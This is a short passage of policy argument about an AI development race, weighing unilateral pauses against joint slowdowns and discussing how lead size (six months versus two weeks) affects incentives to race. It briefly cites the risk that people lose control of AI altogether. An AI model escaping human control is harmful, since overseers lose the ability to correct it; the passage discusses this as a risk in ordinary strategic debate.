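The argument against a long pause at parity is sound for a country acting alone. It has little force against a joint slowdown, in which neither side gains ground, or against safety measures that delay a developer by only days. Winning the race also doesn't make the winner's AI controllable. Rendall and colleagues object to racing mainly because people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country wins.

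A small lead also reduces what a developer can gain by racing. Bostrom's example of an enormous advantage at the end of takeoff assumed a six-month lead. With a two-week lead, the leader has two weeks to turn its advantage into something lasting before the rival reaches the same level. Anyone who thinks that is enough time has a reason to race even at near parity, while anyone who thinks it is too short has less to lose from a joint slowdown and less reason to fear a short pause.
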